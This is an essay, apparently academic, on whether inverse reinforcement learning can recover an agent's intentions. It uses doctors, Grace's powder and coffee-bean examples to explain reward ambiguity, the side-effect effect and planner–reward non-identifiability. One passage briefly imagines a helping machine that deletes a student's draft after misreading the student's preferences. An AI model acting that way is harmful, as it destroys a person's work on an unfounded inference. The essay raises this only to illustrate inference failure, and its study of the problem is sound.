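The doctrine of double effect depends on the narrower idea, what a person intends as an end or a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1949 version by Joseph Mangan with four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
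4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

Plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to minimize the harm, so doctor 1 would lose its protection by ignoring a safer drug. A reward function would help us judge whether a doctor weighs relief against death sensibly, but it would not show whether the doctor meets the second condition.

Doctor 1 chooses the injection knowing that it will bring both relief and death. If deciding on a package means deciding on everything in it, and deciding on something means intending it, then doctor 1 intends the death after all. Rozeboom's *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* reports that Harman and Stewart Goetz deny that people decide on whole packages, while Bratman denies that people intend everything they decide on. Rozeboom thinks Harman and Goetz's view has a serious drawback, because it means decisions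 no longer serve as the conclusions of deliberation. Reward inference evaluates only whole packages, since the value of injecting is the same sum whichever part the doctor was aiming at.

Even someone who knows a person's plan may find it hard to say what the plan includes. Jonathan Bennett observed that Terror Bomber needs the children only to *seem* dead until Enemy surrenders. His plan would work just as well if they were hiding unnoticed in a deep shelter. If he therefore intends only the appearance of death, the doctrine fails to condemn the case that people use to illustrate it. A doctor who kills for an inheritance could similarly say that the plan required only a signed death certificate.

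This is the problem of closeness. The natural response is that the deaths are too close to the bomber's means to count as a side effect, but nobody has found an agreed rule for how close they must be. Defenders of the doctrine have often held that a doctor may remove a pregnant woman's cancerous uterus, foreseeing the death of the fetus, but may not perform an abortion to save her life. Critics reply that the death seems to be either a regretted side effect in both cases or part of the means in both.

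Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose. Terror Bomber does this and Strategic Bomber does not, whether or not the deaths themselves are useful. But Quinn's category also includes acts that many people admire, such as a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to shield others. Quinn can allow some of these acts, since he holds only that such harm needs a greater benefit to justify it, but then something other than the doctrine has to explain why they are permissible.

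Closeness makes it harder for the economist to choose features. If death and a death certificate are separate features, the economist can infer a separate value for each from doctors' choices only if the doctors have faced cases in which one came without the other. Even then, the economist could not tell from those values which of the two a doctor planned to use.

### How people judge side effects

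Ordinary people constantly assign intentions to others, often on very little evidence. *Presumed Innocent?* (Levine, Mikhail and Leslie, 2018) gives the example of someone who raises a hand to answer a question and also catches another student's eye, hits a person who has just stood up, and makes a small breeze. Judging by the behavior alone, any of these could have been the goal. Psychologists have suggested that even infants identify people's goals by assuming that people pursue them in the most efficient way available. IRL relies on a very similar assumption, but it does not help determine which effect was intended when one act is an equally efficient way of producing two.

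Levine and colleagues propose that when an act has one good effect and one bad, people presume that the agent intended the good one unless they learn otherwise. Their experiments with adults and preschool children supported this. This presumption is like the researcher's starting odds of nine to one for doctor 1. It may be reasonable, but it comes from the observer rather than the records.

People's judgments about whether an act was intentional also depend on morality, even when they already know the agent's goal. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a company chairman hears that a new program will increase profits and will also harm the environment, in one story, or help it, in the other. He says he doesn't care at all about the environment and starts the program for the profits.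 Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about the help said he did *not* help it intentionally.

A second experiment, with 42 people, replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill and doesn't care what happens to them. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said the lieutenant intentionally put them there, but when it took them out of the line of fire, 70% said he didn't intentionally take them out. Across both experiments, on a scale from 0 to 6, average blame was 4.8 in the harmful versions and average praise was 1.4 in the helpful ones.

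The chairman has the same reward function in both stories, with a positive value for profit and zero for the environment, and he makes the same choice. A reward model of the chairman alone therefore gives no reason to expect people to judge the two effects differently. Yet 82% called the effect intentional in one story and, by Knobe's later account, only 23% did in the other.

Researchers have since found the effect with other stories, languages and groups of people. In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler list many of these replications and test a rival explanation, that people say "intentionally" only to avoid seeming to excuse the chairman. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood had reported in 2021 that the effect disappeared when people could say that the chairman harmed the environment knowingly and deserved blame, but did not harm it intentionally.

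Sytsma and colleagues asked 67 people to rank four statements, which let them blame the chairman with or without calling the harm intentional. About 52% ranked first the statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame, and 21% ranked first the statement that he was to blame but did not harm it intentionally. In a further study of 250 people, ratings did not differ significantly between those who saw one statement and those who saw all four. The samples are modest, but the results count against the view that people who call the harm intentional are only expressing blame.

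The stories say that the chairman acted for profit, and Knobe asked only whether he affected the environment *intentionally*, so the results do not show that people misjudge the intention with which he acted. If Bratman is right, the chairman could have harmed the environment intentionally without intending to. The results are more worrying for an engineer who asks people to label whether acts are intentional and trains a system on the answers, because the labels will partly reflect what the labelers think is wrong. The results also threaten the doctrine of double effect. If people call a death intended because they already condemn the act, they cannot justify condemning it by saying that the death was intended.

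### Writing the intention into the model

An economist could respond to this by building a richer model of desires and beliefs. Sinhababu's *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2013) defends the older view that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs, against critics including Bratman. If that view is right, a model with the right desires and beliefs should not need to represent intentions separately.

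The simplest approach is to count only the values that motivated the doctor. The colleague who acted for relief then gets 1.5 for relief and 0 for death, and the other gets the reverse. Their reward functions now differ, but neither includes everything that colleague values. The first colleague also values an earlier death and might act on that tomorrow, so the function may have to change from one patient to the next, and a function that changes this way is of little use for prediction.

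Another way is to include the doctor's plan in the state, so that "at the bedside, aiming at relief" and "at the bedside, aiming at death" are different states. This can represent the two colleagues correctly. But they now differ in state rather than in reward, and the economist cannot see which state a doctor is in.

The economist could instead give the doctor a bonus for keeping to a plan. Bratman argues against treating intentions as extra reasons in this way. Suppose a doctor rashly decides on a treatment worth −0.5, when doing nothing is worth 0. A bonus of 1 raises the treatment's value to 0.5, so merely making the bad decision is enough to justify acting on it. A bonus of 0.3 would avoid that, but it makes the plan just one more consideration to weigh. Someone who intends an end is supposed to take the necessary means or give up the end, and a small bonus does not capture that demand.

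Finally, the economist could add the feature "death brought about on purpose" and give doctor 2 a reward of 3 for it. The reward function would then represent the intention directly. But to decide whether each injection has this feature, the economist would already have to know why the doctor gave it.

Two doctors with different intentions may still have to differ somewhere in what they *would* do. Bratman's account suggests where to look, since a committed person searches for means and rules out conflicting options. But if the doctors have the same values, beliefs and noise, the softmax model gives them the same chance of each action in every situation, even untried ones. If their actual chances differ in some situation, something else is guiding them, and the model has left it out. Otherwise, no record of what they do could tell them apart.

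## What demonstrations reveal about rewards

The health economist must recover a doctor's reward function before looking for an intention in it. In the ideal case, the record never ends, the doctor has no false beliefs about the drug, and the economist knows the noise σ and the discount factor β. How much of the reward function does the record then determine?

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if every state keeps recurring, the share of visits to a state on which the agent takes a given action converges to the probability of that action there. An endless record therefore determines the policy, and once the economist knows it, more records from the same ward add nothing. This leaves the mathematical question of which reward functions produce that policy.

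### Reward functions that share a record

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a data source as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns the unlimited data an agent with that reward function would produce. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). The data can identify the true reward function's group, but not which member of the group it is.

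A use of the reward function is another function, g, which returns whatever the user wants to compute. The use tolerates the ambiguity in the data if

whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), also g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In that case it doesn't matter which member of the group an algorithm happens to return.

In the injection example, f returns the doctor's chance of injecting, which is 0.88 for both doctor 1 and doctor 2, so their reward functions are in the same group. If g returns the best way to reproduce the doctor's prescriptions in this ward, g tolerates the ambiguity. But suppose g returns the chance that the doctor will use the safer new drug from earlier, at the same cost of 1. Using it is worth 4 − 1 = 3 to doctor 1 and 0 − 1 = −1 to doctor 2, so the chances are 0.95 and 0.27. No algorithm could work out from the old record which of these chances is correct for a given doctor, because anything computed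 from f(R) is the same for every reward function in the group.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that when people use IRL to understand an agent's motives, the result must capture the agent's "true intentions", which imitation does not require. But g has to be a function of the reward function alone, and the doctor's intention is not. The two colleagues who each value relief and an earlier death at 1.5 have the same reward function but different intentions. The framework can still show whether a record determines the values that an economist would use as evidence of an intention.

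### Why noisy choices reveal more

If a doctor always takes the best option and the record shows only injections, the economist learns that injecting is worth more than doing nothing, but not how much more. The difference in value could be 0.01 or 1,000.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume an agent that takes every optimal action some of the time and never takes any other. A second reward function R′ is then compatible with the agent's policy exactly when it is possible to give each state s a number Ψ(s) such that, averaging over the next state s′,

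R′(s, a, s′) + β Ψ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s) for every action a, with equality only for the actions the agent takes.

Ψ(s) is the value of state s under the new reward function. The condition keeps the old best actions best and lets all the others be worse by any amount. If the agent may not show every optimal action, the data narrow down the reward function even less. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any record of behavior. This is an extreme case of the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described.

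A doctor who sometimes departs from the best option reveals more about the rewards than one who always chooses it, provided the departures follow the softmax rule. The odds of 880 to 120 then show both that injecting has the higher reward and that the difference is about 2.

Theorists distinguish two agents of this kind. A Boltzmann-rational agent applies the softmax rule to values that it computes as if it were going to choose perfectly from the next step on. A maximum-entropy agent allows for its own later randomness. Skalse and colleagues show that the two leave exactly the same ambiguity. Softmax probabilities stay the same only if the values of all the actions in a state rise or fall together. Two changes to a reward function have this property, alone or combined, and no others do:

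- Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps.
- Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action, without changing the average.

Neither ambiguity matters to an engineer working only in the environment where the observer collected the data. Skalse (2025) proves in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any two reward functions with the same noisy policy also rank all policies in the same order in that environment. But the two ambiguities have very different consequences for someone who wants to know what the agent was trying to do.

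### Coffee, beans and potential shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it never changes which policies are best. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and give any state in which the process ends a potential of 0. The new reward function is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + β Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent receives the potential of each state, discounted by one step, on the way in and pays it back on the way out.

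Suppose someone who wants coffee has to fetch beans first. Fetching the beans has a reward of 0, making the coffee has a reward of 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the state "has beans" is given a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0, the reward for fetching the beans becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the reward for making the coffee becomes 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. For anyone who has the beans, the reward for leaving without coffee falls from 0 to −10.

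The total value of anything the person could do is the same under both reward functions, even though the person now appears to want beans and not to care about coffee.

| What the person does | Original rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches beans and makes coffee | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |
| Fetches beans and leaves without coffee | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Fetches beans for a machine that works half the time, and leaves if it fails | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 9 − 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
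| Fetches beans and keeps them forever | 0 | 9 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = 0 |
| Buys a cup of coffee instead | 10 | 10 |

In the fourth row, each further step with the beans lowers the reward by 1, because the person gains 0.9 × 10 and loses 10. Over an endless future, these discounted losses add up to exactly the 9 that the person gained from the beans.

The agreement is general. Along any path that starts in state s₀, the added terms are

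β Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + β² Φ(s₂) − β Φ(s₁) + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel and the sum is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. For someone who starts with the beans in hand, every option is worth 10 less, and making coffee is still worth 10 more than leaving. The softmax rule depends only on differences in value, so the choice probabilities don't change either. This argument doesn't depend on which actions lead to which states, so behavior is the same under both rewards in every environment built from these states, as long as the discount factor stays at 0.9.

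A person who wanted beans for their own sake would have a different reward function, with 9 for the beans, 0 for the coffee and 0 for leaving. That person would fetch beans even if the coffee machine were broken. Under both the original and the shaped function, fetching beans for a broken machine is worth nothing, and the natural answer to Anscombe's "Why are you fetching beans?" is "To make coffee."

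Potential shaping is therefore not, by itself, a reason to attribute a different intention. Perhaps two people could differ in how they feel along the way, and the difference could happen to match the two sets of numbers. One might enjoy finding the beans and dread going home without coffee, while the other enjoys only the coffee. Both could still be fetching the beans for the sake of the coffee.

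Reading one entry of a reward function on its own can be misleading. If the function assigns 0 to making coffee and 10 to buying a cup at the shop, an analyst who looks only at the first entry will wrongly report that the person places no value on coffee.

The match fails if the discount factor changes. Suppose the person becomes impatient and β drops to 0.5. Fetching beans and making coffee is then worth 5 under the original rewards and 9 under the shaped ones. Fetching beans and leaving is worth 0 and 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4, respectively. An engineer who kept the shaped function would therefore predict pointless trips for beans. In both cases, the shaped value is too high by the change in the discount factor times the potential, (0.9 − 0.5) × 10 = 4.

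Skalse uses a similar example with three states to explain a theorem about the distance between reward functions, which is 0 when they rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. Two reward functions that are indistinguishable at one discount factor can be arbitrarily close to a distance of 1 at another, even if the two discount factors are nearly equal. This holds whenever the agent's actions have some influence on which state comes next, because potentials have no upper limit. With a potential of 1,000 on "has beans", moving the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.89 produces an error of 10, which is as much as the coffee is worth.

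### A second discount rate or a second environment

If a change in the discount factor exposes potential shaping, an observer could use one to recover the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that this works, for maximum-entropy agents whose reward depends on the state and the action. They begin with a single environment. For any policy π that gives every action some chance, and any choice at all of a number v(s) for each state, exactly one reward function produces that policy and makes v(s) the value of being in state s:

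r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − β × (the average of v over the next state).

A policy leaves much of the reward function undetermined. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 40 entries, but the policy provides only 30 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The remaining 10 unknowns are the values of the 10 states, which the policy does not determine.

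If every v(s) is zero, the reward for each action is simply σ times the logarithm of its probability. For doctor 1, the reward is then −0.13 for injecting and −2.13 for doing nothing, which gives the correct difference of 2. In a longer process, this reward function describes an agent who does each thing for its own sake and never looks ahead. A reward function of this kind can explain any noisy policy, so apparent planning in a single environment cannot prove that an agent does one thing for the sake of another. Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods implicitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

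Now suppose the observer sees two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors, or in environments with different transition rules. The formula gives an expression for r(s, a) from each policy, and the two must be equal. With 10 states and 4 actions, that makes 40 equations for 20 unknown state values. Cao and colleagues call the two settings value-distinguishing if they differ enough for these equations to determine the reward function up to an added constant. If the settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

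The theorem requires the observer to know that both agents have the same reward function. That is a strong assumption about two different people. It is more plausible for one person who moves between two environments, although the person's values might change with the move.

This result differs from the coffee example, where the two reward functions matched in every environment with the same discount factor. The difference arises because Cao and colleagues do not let the reward depend on the next state. Suppose an observer watches the person while the shop always has beans, and records a reward of 9 for the action "go to the shop". Then the shop closes, and anyone who goes there comes back with nothing. If the reward can depend on the next state, the shaped function gives 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 for a trip that ends empty-handed, just as the original does. If it can't, the reward for the trip is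 still 9, and the shaped function predicts that the person will keep walking to a closed shop. An observer who saw the person stay at home could then rule out the shaped function.

Whether potential shaping survives a change of dynamics therefore depends on an assumption about what agents can value. The results differ on this point.

| Work | The reward may depend on | Does potential shaping survive a change of dynamics? |
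|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | State, action and next state | Yes |
| Skalse and Abate | State, action and next state | Yes |
| Skalse | State, action and next state | Yes |
| Cao and colleagues | State and action | Only as an added constant, if the environments differ enough |
| Kang | State and action | Not in general |

Leaving out the next state means assuming that, once the agent has acted, the outcome doesn't affect the reward. Skalse and colleagues note that this assumption may or may not be justified. It fits someone who walks to the shop because they enjoy the walk, but it fits poorly if they go to get beans. A modeler can often get around the restriction by adding states that record the outcome, but then the observer needs data on those states. This problem affects the result about two discount factors less, because in a fixed environment only the average reward of each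 action affects behavior, and two discount factors can determine that average up to a constant even if the reward depends on the next state.

Cao and colleagues also show that a deadline can take the place of a second environment. Suppose the observer knows when the process will stop and that whatever the person holds at the end is worth nothing. One step before the deadline, there is time to fetch beans but not to make coffee. The person then has no reason to fetch beans under the original reward function, but still gets a reward of 9 for doing so under the shaped one. The general theorem, which extends work by Kim and colleagues, requires that the rewards stay the same over time, that the agent could be in any of the states at some common time, and that different plans keep it in the various states for sufficiently different lengths of time.

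Economists often resolve this ambiguity with an assumption instead. Under what Kang calls the anchor-action assumption, which goes back to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, the analyst fixes the reward of one action in every state. This supplies the one number per state that the policy leaves undetermined. If the reward for leaving is 0 in every state, the shaped coffee function is ruled out, because it subtracts 10 for leaving with the beans. The injection example also has an anchor, a reward of 0 for doing nothing. An anchor makes the answer unique, but the observer assumes the anchor rather than learning it from the agent.

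### When an action can turn out more than one way

The other ambiguity that a noisy policy leaves is redistribution, which arises only if the reward can depend on the next state. Suppose a new painkiller works in half of patients and has no other effect. One doctor values relief at 4. Another wants the drug to fail, perhaps to embarrass the rival who invented it, and values failure at 4. If prescribing the drug carries a penalty of 1, it is worth 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 to each doctor, and each prescribes it 73% of the time.

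Then the manufacturer improves the drug so that it works in 90% of patients. Prescribing it is now worth 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 to the first doctor and 0.1 × 4 − 1 = −0.6 to the second. The first prescribes it 93% of the time and the second 35%. An economist who had recorded only that "prescribing" was worth 1 would have expected both to keep prescribing it 73% of the time.

This ambiguity bears on intention because the records from before the improvement fit both doctors, though one prescribes the drug hoping it will work and the other hoping it won't. The later records remove the ambiguity. If x is the value of success and y the value of failure, the first doctor's choices show that 0.5x + 0.5y = 2 before the improvement and 0.9x + 0.1y = 3.6 after it, so x must be 4 and y must be 0.

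Without the second set of records, the inferred reward function can go badly wrong. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward function, another can match it perfectly in the original environment and yet assign any average reward to each action whose consequences change in a new environment. Skalse illustrates this with an agent on a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands straight ahead or on either diagonal with equal probability. Two reward functions both favor going right there. When the floor is dry and every step goes where the agent aims, one still favors right, but the other favors left.

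These are worst cases. An algorithm biased toward simple reward functions would probably never select the one that flips from right to left. But that bias is an assumption about the agent, much like the economist's anchor.

### Effects that always occur together

The definition of redistribution also covers outcomes that never happen. Since these outcomes have zero probability, their rewards can change by any amount without affecting the average. In the injection example, the drug always works, and the two doctors differ only in the rewards they assign to outcomes that never happen.

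| What follows the injection | Reward for doctor 1 | Reward for doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relief and an earlier death | 2 | 2 |
| Relief only | 3 | −1 |
| An earlier death only | −2 | 2 |
| Neither | −1 | −1 |

Only the outcome in the first row ever occurs in the ward, and there the doctors agree.

Most applied work would use a linear reward function, as this example does, rather than list a separate reward for each outcome. Such a function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Injecting brings one unit each of relief and death, and doing nothing brings neither, so the two options differ by (1, 1) and the choices determine only the sum of the two weights. Moving 4 units of weight from relief to death turns doctor 1's weights, (4, −1), into doctor 2's, (0, 3), and leaves the sum at 3.

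Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a standard method for inferring linear rewards that depend on the state and the action. The method chooses the weights by minimizing a loss. Two sets of weights produce the same behavior exactly when the loss is flat in the direction of the difference between them. For a single choice between two options with σ = 1, the curvature of the loss is the product of the two choice probabilities and the square of the change in the lead. Raising both of doctor 1's weights together gives a curvature of 0.88 × 0.12 × 2² = 0.42, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount gives zero.

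They also prove that the flat directions are the same whatever the agent values. The economist can therefore work out before collecting any data that demonstrations from this ward will never separate relief from death, for any doctor. In the other directions, the squared error in the weights is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so ten times as many reduce it to about a tenth. But the error measure weights each direction by its curvature, so a mistake in a flat direction adds nothing to it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid the problem in their main theorems by assuming that there are no flat directions, but that assumption fails in the ward.

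More variety in the data helps only if it separates the effects. Suppose doctors can also give a half dose, which brings half the relief and half the shortening of life. The options now differ by (0.5, 0.5) as well as (1, 1), but those point in the same direction, so the economist can still infer only the sum of the weights. Cases where the patient was already unconscious and had no pain to relieve would separate the two effects. Injecting such a patient is worth −1 − 1 = −2 to doctor 1 and 3 − 1 = 2 to doctor 2, so doctor 1 would do it 12% of the time and doctor 2 88% of the time. The economist would learn more from a few of these cases than from any number of half doses.

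With the correct weights, the economist could infer each doctor's intention from the doctor's values with some confidence, unlike in the case of the two colleagues. With weights of (0, 3), an earlier death is the only thing in the model that gives doctor 2 a reason to inject, so if doctor 2 injects for a reason, it is to bring about the death or something the death leads to. With weights of (4, −1), doctor 1's only reason is relief, and since the drug does not relieve pain by killing the patient, the death is a side effect.

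### Wanting the means or wanting the end

Adding a constant to every reward in an endless process does not change what an agent is trying to do, and neither does potential shaping at a fixed discount factor. Uncertainty about which of several effects the agent values does matter for identifying its intention. These two kinds of ambiguity are easy to confuse when one effect always follows another, because both then seem to move reward from an end to a means.

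Suppose doctor 2 stands to inherit from the patient one step after the death, and the discount factor is 0.9. Doctor 2 might value the death itself at 3, or might care only about the inheritance and value it at 3.33, which is worth 0.9 × 3.33 ≈ 3 at the time of the death. Shaping the second reward function with a potential of 3.33 on the state in which the patient has died and the estate is unsettled gives a reward of 3 for the death, 0 for the inheritance, and −3.33 for being left out of the will.

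| Reward function | Chance of injecting when doctor 2 will inherit | Chance when the patient has changed the will |
|---|---|---|
| Death 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Inheritance 3.33 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Death 3, inheritance 0, being left out −3.33 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The second and third functions describe the same preferences, although only the third attaches a positive reward to the death. The first and third differ only in the penalty for being left out of the will, but the first describes someone who wants the patient dead, while the third describes someone who wants the money. As long as doctor 2 is in every patient's will, the ward's records provide no evidence about that penalty. To find out whether doctor 2 wants the death for its own sake, the economist needs to know whether doctor 2 still gives the injections when there is nothing to inherit.

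## When beliefs and rationality are also unknown

In 2007, Liane Young, Fiery Cushman and colleagues studied moral judgment using stories that varied a person's belief and the outcome separately. In one such story, Grace is visiting a chemical plant with a friend and stirs a white powder into the friend's coffee. Grace believes the powder is sugar in some versions and poison in others, and either belief can be true or false. If the powder is poison, the friend dies. *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia* describes a German version with 24 stories, in which people rated how permissible each act was on a seven-point scale.

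In the two versions where the friend dies, Grace makes the same movements with the same result, and only her belief differs. The Grace who thought the powder was sugar poisoned her friend unintentionally, like Anscombe's pumper who doesn't know about the poison. The health economist has not faced this problem so far because, in the injection example, every doctor knew what the drug does.

### How belief and desire trade off

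Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to Grace, that the noise σ is 1, and that she thinks the powder is poison with probability q. Stirring it in is then worth

q × (value of her friend's death) + (1 − q) × (value of her friend's sweeter coffee).

Very different people can arrive at the same total.

| | Chance of poison, in Grace's opinion | Value of sweeter coffee | Value of the death | Value of stirring |
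|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0 | 2 | −100 | 2 |
| Reckless | 0.01 | 3.03 | −100 | 2 |
| Gambling on a death | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Murderous | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each of them stirs in the powder 88% of the time. An observer who knows what Grace wants can infer what she believed. For example, if she would hate her friend to die, she must have thought the powder was almost certainly sugar. An observer who knows that she had read the label can infer what she wanted. But an observer who knows neither her desires nor her beliefs can explain the act with almost any desire by choosing a belief to match.

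Even the right reward function might not reveal the intention behind an act. If Grace values the sweeter coffee at 2 and the death also at 2, stirring is worth 2 to her whether she thinks the powder is sugar or poison. If she thinks it's sugar, she can only be acting to please her friend, and if she thinks it's poison, she can only be acting to kill. The two colleagues in the ward also had the same values and different intentions, but it was hard to say how they differed, whereas here the difference is in what Grace believes.

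Rationality can trade off against desire in the same way. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that if an analyst rescales all the rewards and the noise by the same factor, the predicted choices don't change. If doctor 1's values were twice as large and σ were 2 instead of 1, doctor 1 would still inject 88% of the time. This ambiguity is mild, because doctor 1 would still like relief and dislike death in the same proportion. But if σ could be −1, the softmax rule would describe someone who tends to choose the worse option. A doctor with σ = −1 and all of doctor 1's numbers reversed, who hated relief and welcomed death, would also inject 88% of the time.

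### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general argument. They use the term "planner" for everything that leads from a person's reward function to their behavior, including their reasoning, biases, false beliefs and limited attention. Formally, a planner p maps a reward function R to a policy π. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

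They then assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's entire policy, and so could predict anything the person does. Even with this knowledge, an observer watching a doctor who injects patients in pain and leaves all others alone could still choose any of these pairs.

| Planner | Reward function | The doctor, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best option | Relief is good, an earlier death slightly bad | Competent, and wants to relieve pain |
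| Chooses the worst option | Relief is bad, an earlier death slightly good | Wants patients to suffer, and always gets it wrong |
| Chooses the best option, but believes the drug is harmless | Relief is good, an earlier death terrible | Careful and misinformed |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever the rewards | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the doctor in fact does, 0 for anything else | Wants only to do exactly this |

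Their no-free-lunch theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy.

The ambiguity is worse when the planner is unknown than when it is known. Amin and Singh could remove much of the ambiguity by watching an agent in many environments because they assumed it would act optimally in all of them. Without such an assumption, the planner may respond differently in every environment, so new observations can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

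The ambiguity also matters to anyone who wants to help the person. A policy's regret is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues: for any policy a helper follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. If the person's behavior cannot exclude any reward function, the helper cannot rule out a regret this large.

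### Why simplicity doesn't choose the right pair

A natural response is that some of these accounts are absurd, and that a sensible observer would prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when they reject strange theories that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both.

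1. Any program that outputs a compatible planner and reward function needs only a few more lines to output the policy, since it just has to apply one to the other. The policy is therefore never much more complex than any pair that produces it.
2. A program that outputs the policy needs only a few more lines to output "follow this policy as a fixed habit" and a reward of zero.
3. The account on which the doctor wants nothing is therefore within a few lines of the simplest account possible.

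The same reasoning applies to the doctor who wants only to do exactly what he or she does. It also applies to the reversed pair, (−p, −R), in which the planner seeks the worst result according to a reversed reward function. Reversing both signs takes almost no extra code, so this pair is about as simple as (p, R). Engineers write programs that minimize a loss as readily as programs that maximize a reward.

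These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true account of a given person is the shortest program, but they would need to know that account in advance. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either.

So far the argument shows only that some bad accounts are about as simple as any account can be. To conclude that simplicity would mislead an observer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible account to be much more complex, which they only conjecture. They point out that a full account of someone's biases would have to include many specific numbers. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about which choices are irrational,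 sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument, and have failed for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality.

The conjecture is open to doubt. If a person's behavior really does come from the kinds of desires and biases that a sensible account describes, that account may be the shortest way to generate the behavior, even if it is very long. The habit account would then be slightly longer, because it would have to generate the policy in the same way and then add a few lines. A short program can also contain instructions that nobody could recover from its output, so the sensible account need not be longer just because it contains information that the policy doesn't, such as which choices are mistakes.

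Another objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, but someone could instead propose that the universe started empty and that its only law is a list of everything that happens. If simplicity can't rule that out, the problem isn't specific to human desires. One answer is that the split between planner and reward matters more than the split between laws and starting conditions. An observer can predict what the doctor will do from the policy alone, but to know what the doctor was trying to do, the observer has to decide which parts of the behavior express a desire and which express a mistake.

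Neither objection deals with the reversed pair, which is about as simple as the sensible one even if the conjecture is false, so something other than simplicity has to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observers cannot learn these assumptions from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

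### Learning how someone plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make as few assumptions about human biases as possible. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If we assume the student is noisily rational, we cannot tell whether they underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An analyst who attributed the behavior entirely to short-sightedness might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

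Their approach first assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This rules out a planner that changes arbitrarily between tasks, but not one that consistently seeks the worst result. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. In the second case, a neural network learns how the person plans from the tasks with known rewards, and the observer uses it to infer the rewards in the others.

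One experiment inferred rewards from the behavior of simulated agents that moved around a grid with various biases, such as overconfidence or an inability to plan far ahead. Learning how the agents planned gave better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network used to learn this could only approximate planning, and its errors were much larger than the benefit. Even when some of the true rewards were supplied, an exact model of planning that was slightly wrong about the agent did better than a flexible model that had to learn how the agent planned.

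*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a system to infer rewards directly from behavior, without a model of the planner, using tasks where the rewards are known. It also lists earlier projects that used known rewards to estimate how noisy people's choices are or what they believe about their surroundings. One estimated drivers' skill using the fact that they don't want to hit obstacles.

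The powder story shows why known rewards are useful. Suppose Grace put powder from the same jar into her own coffee. We can be fairly sure that she doesn't want to die, so she must have thought it was sugar. If she still thought so when she made her friend's coffee, she was not trying to kill anyone. This inference depends on the assumption that Grace wants to live, which hardly anybody would dispute.

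### Recovering beliefs and rewards together

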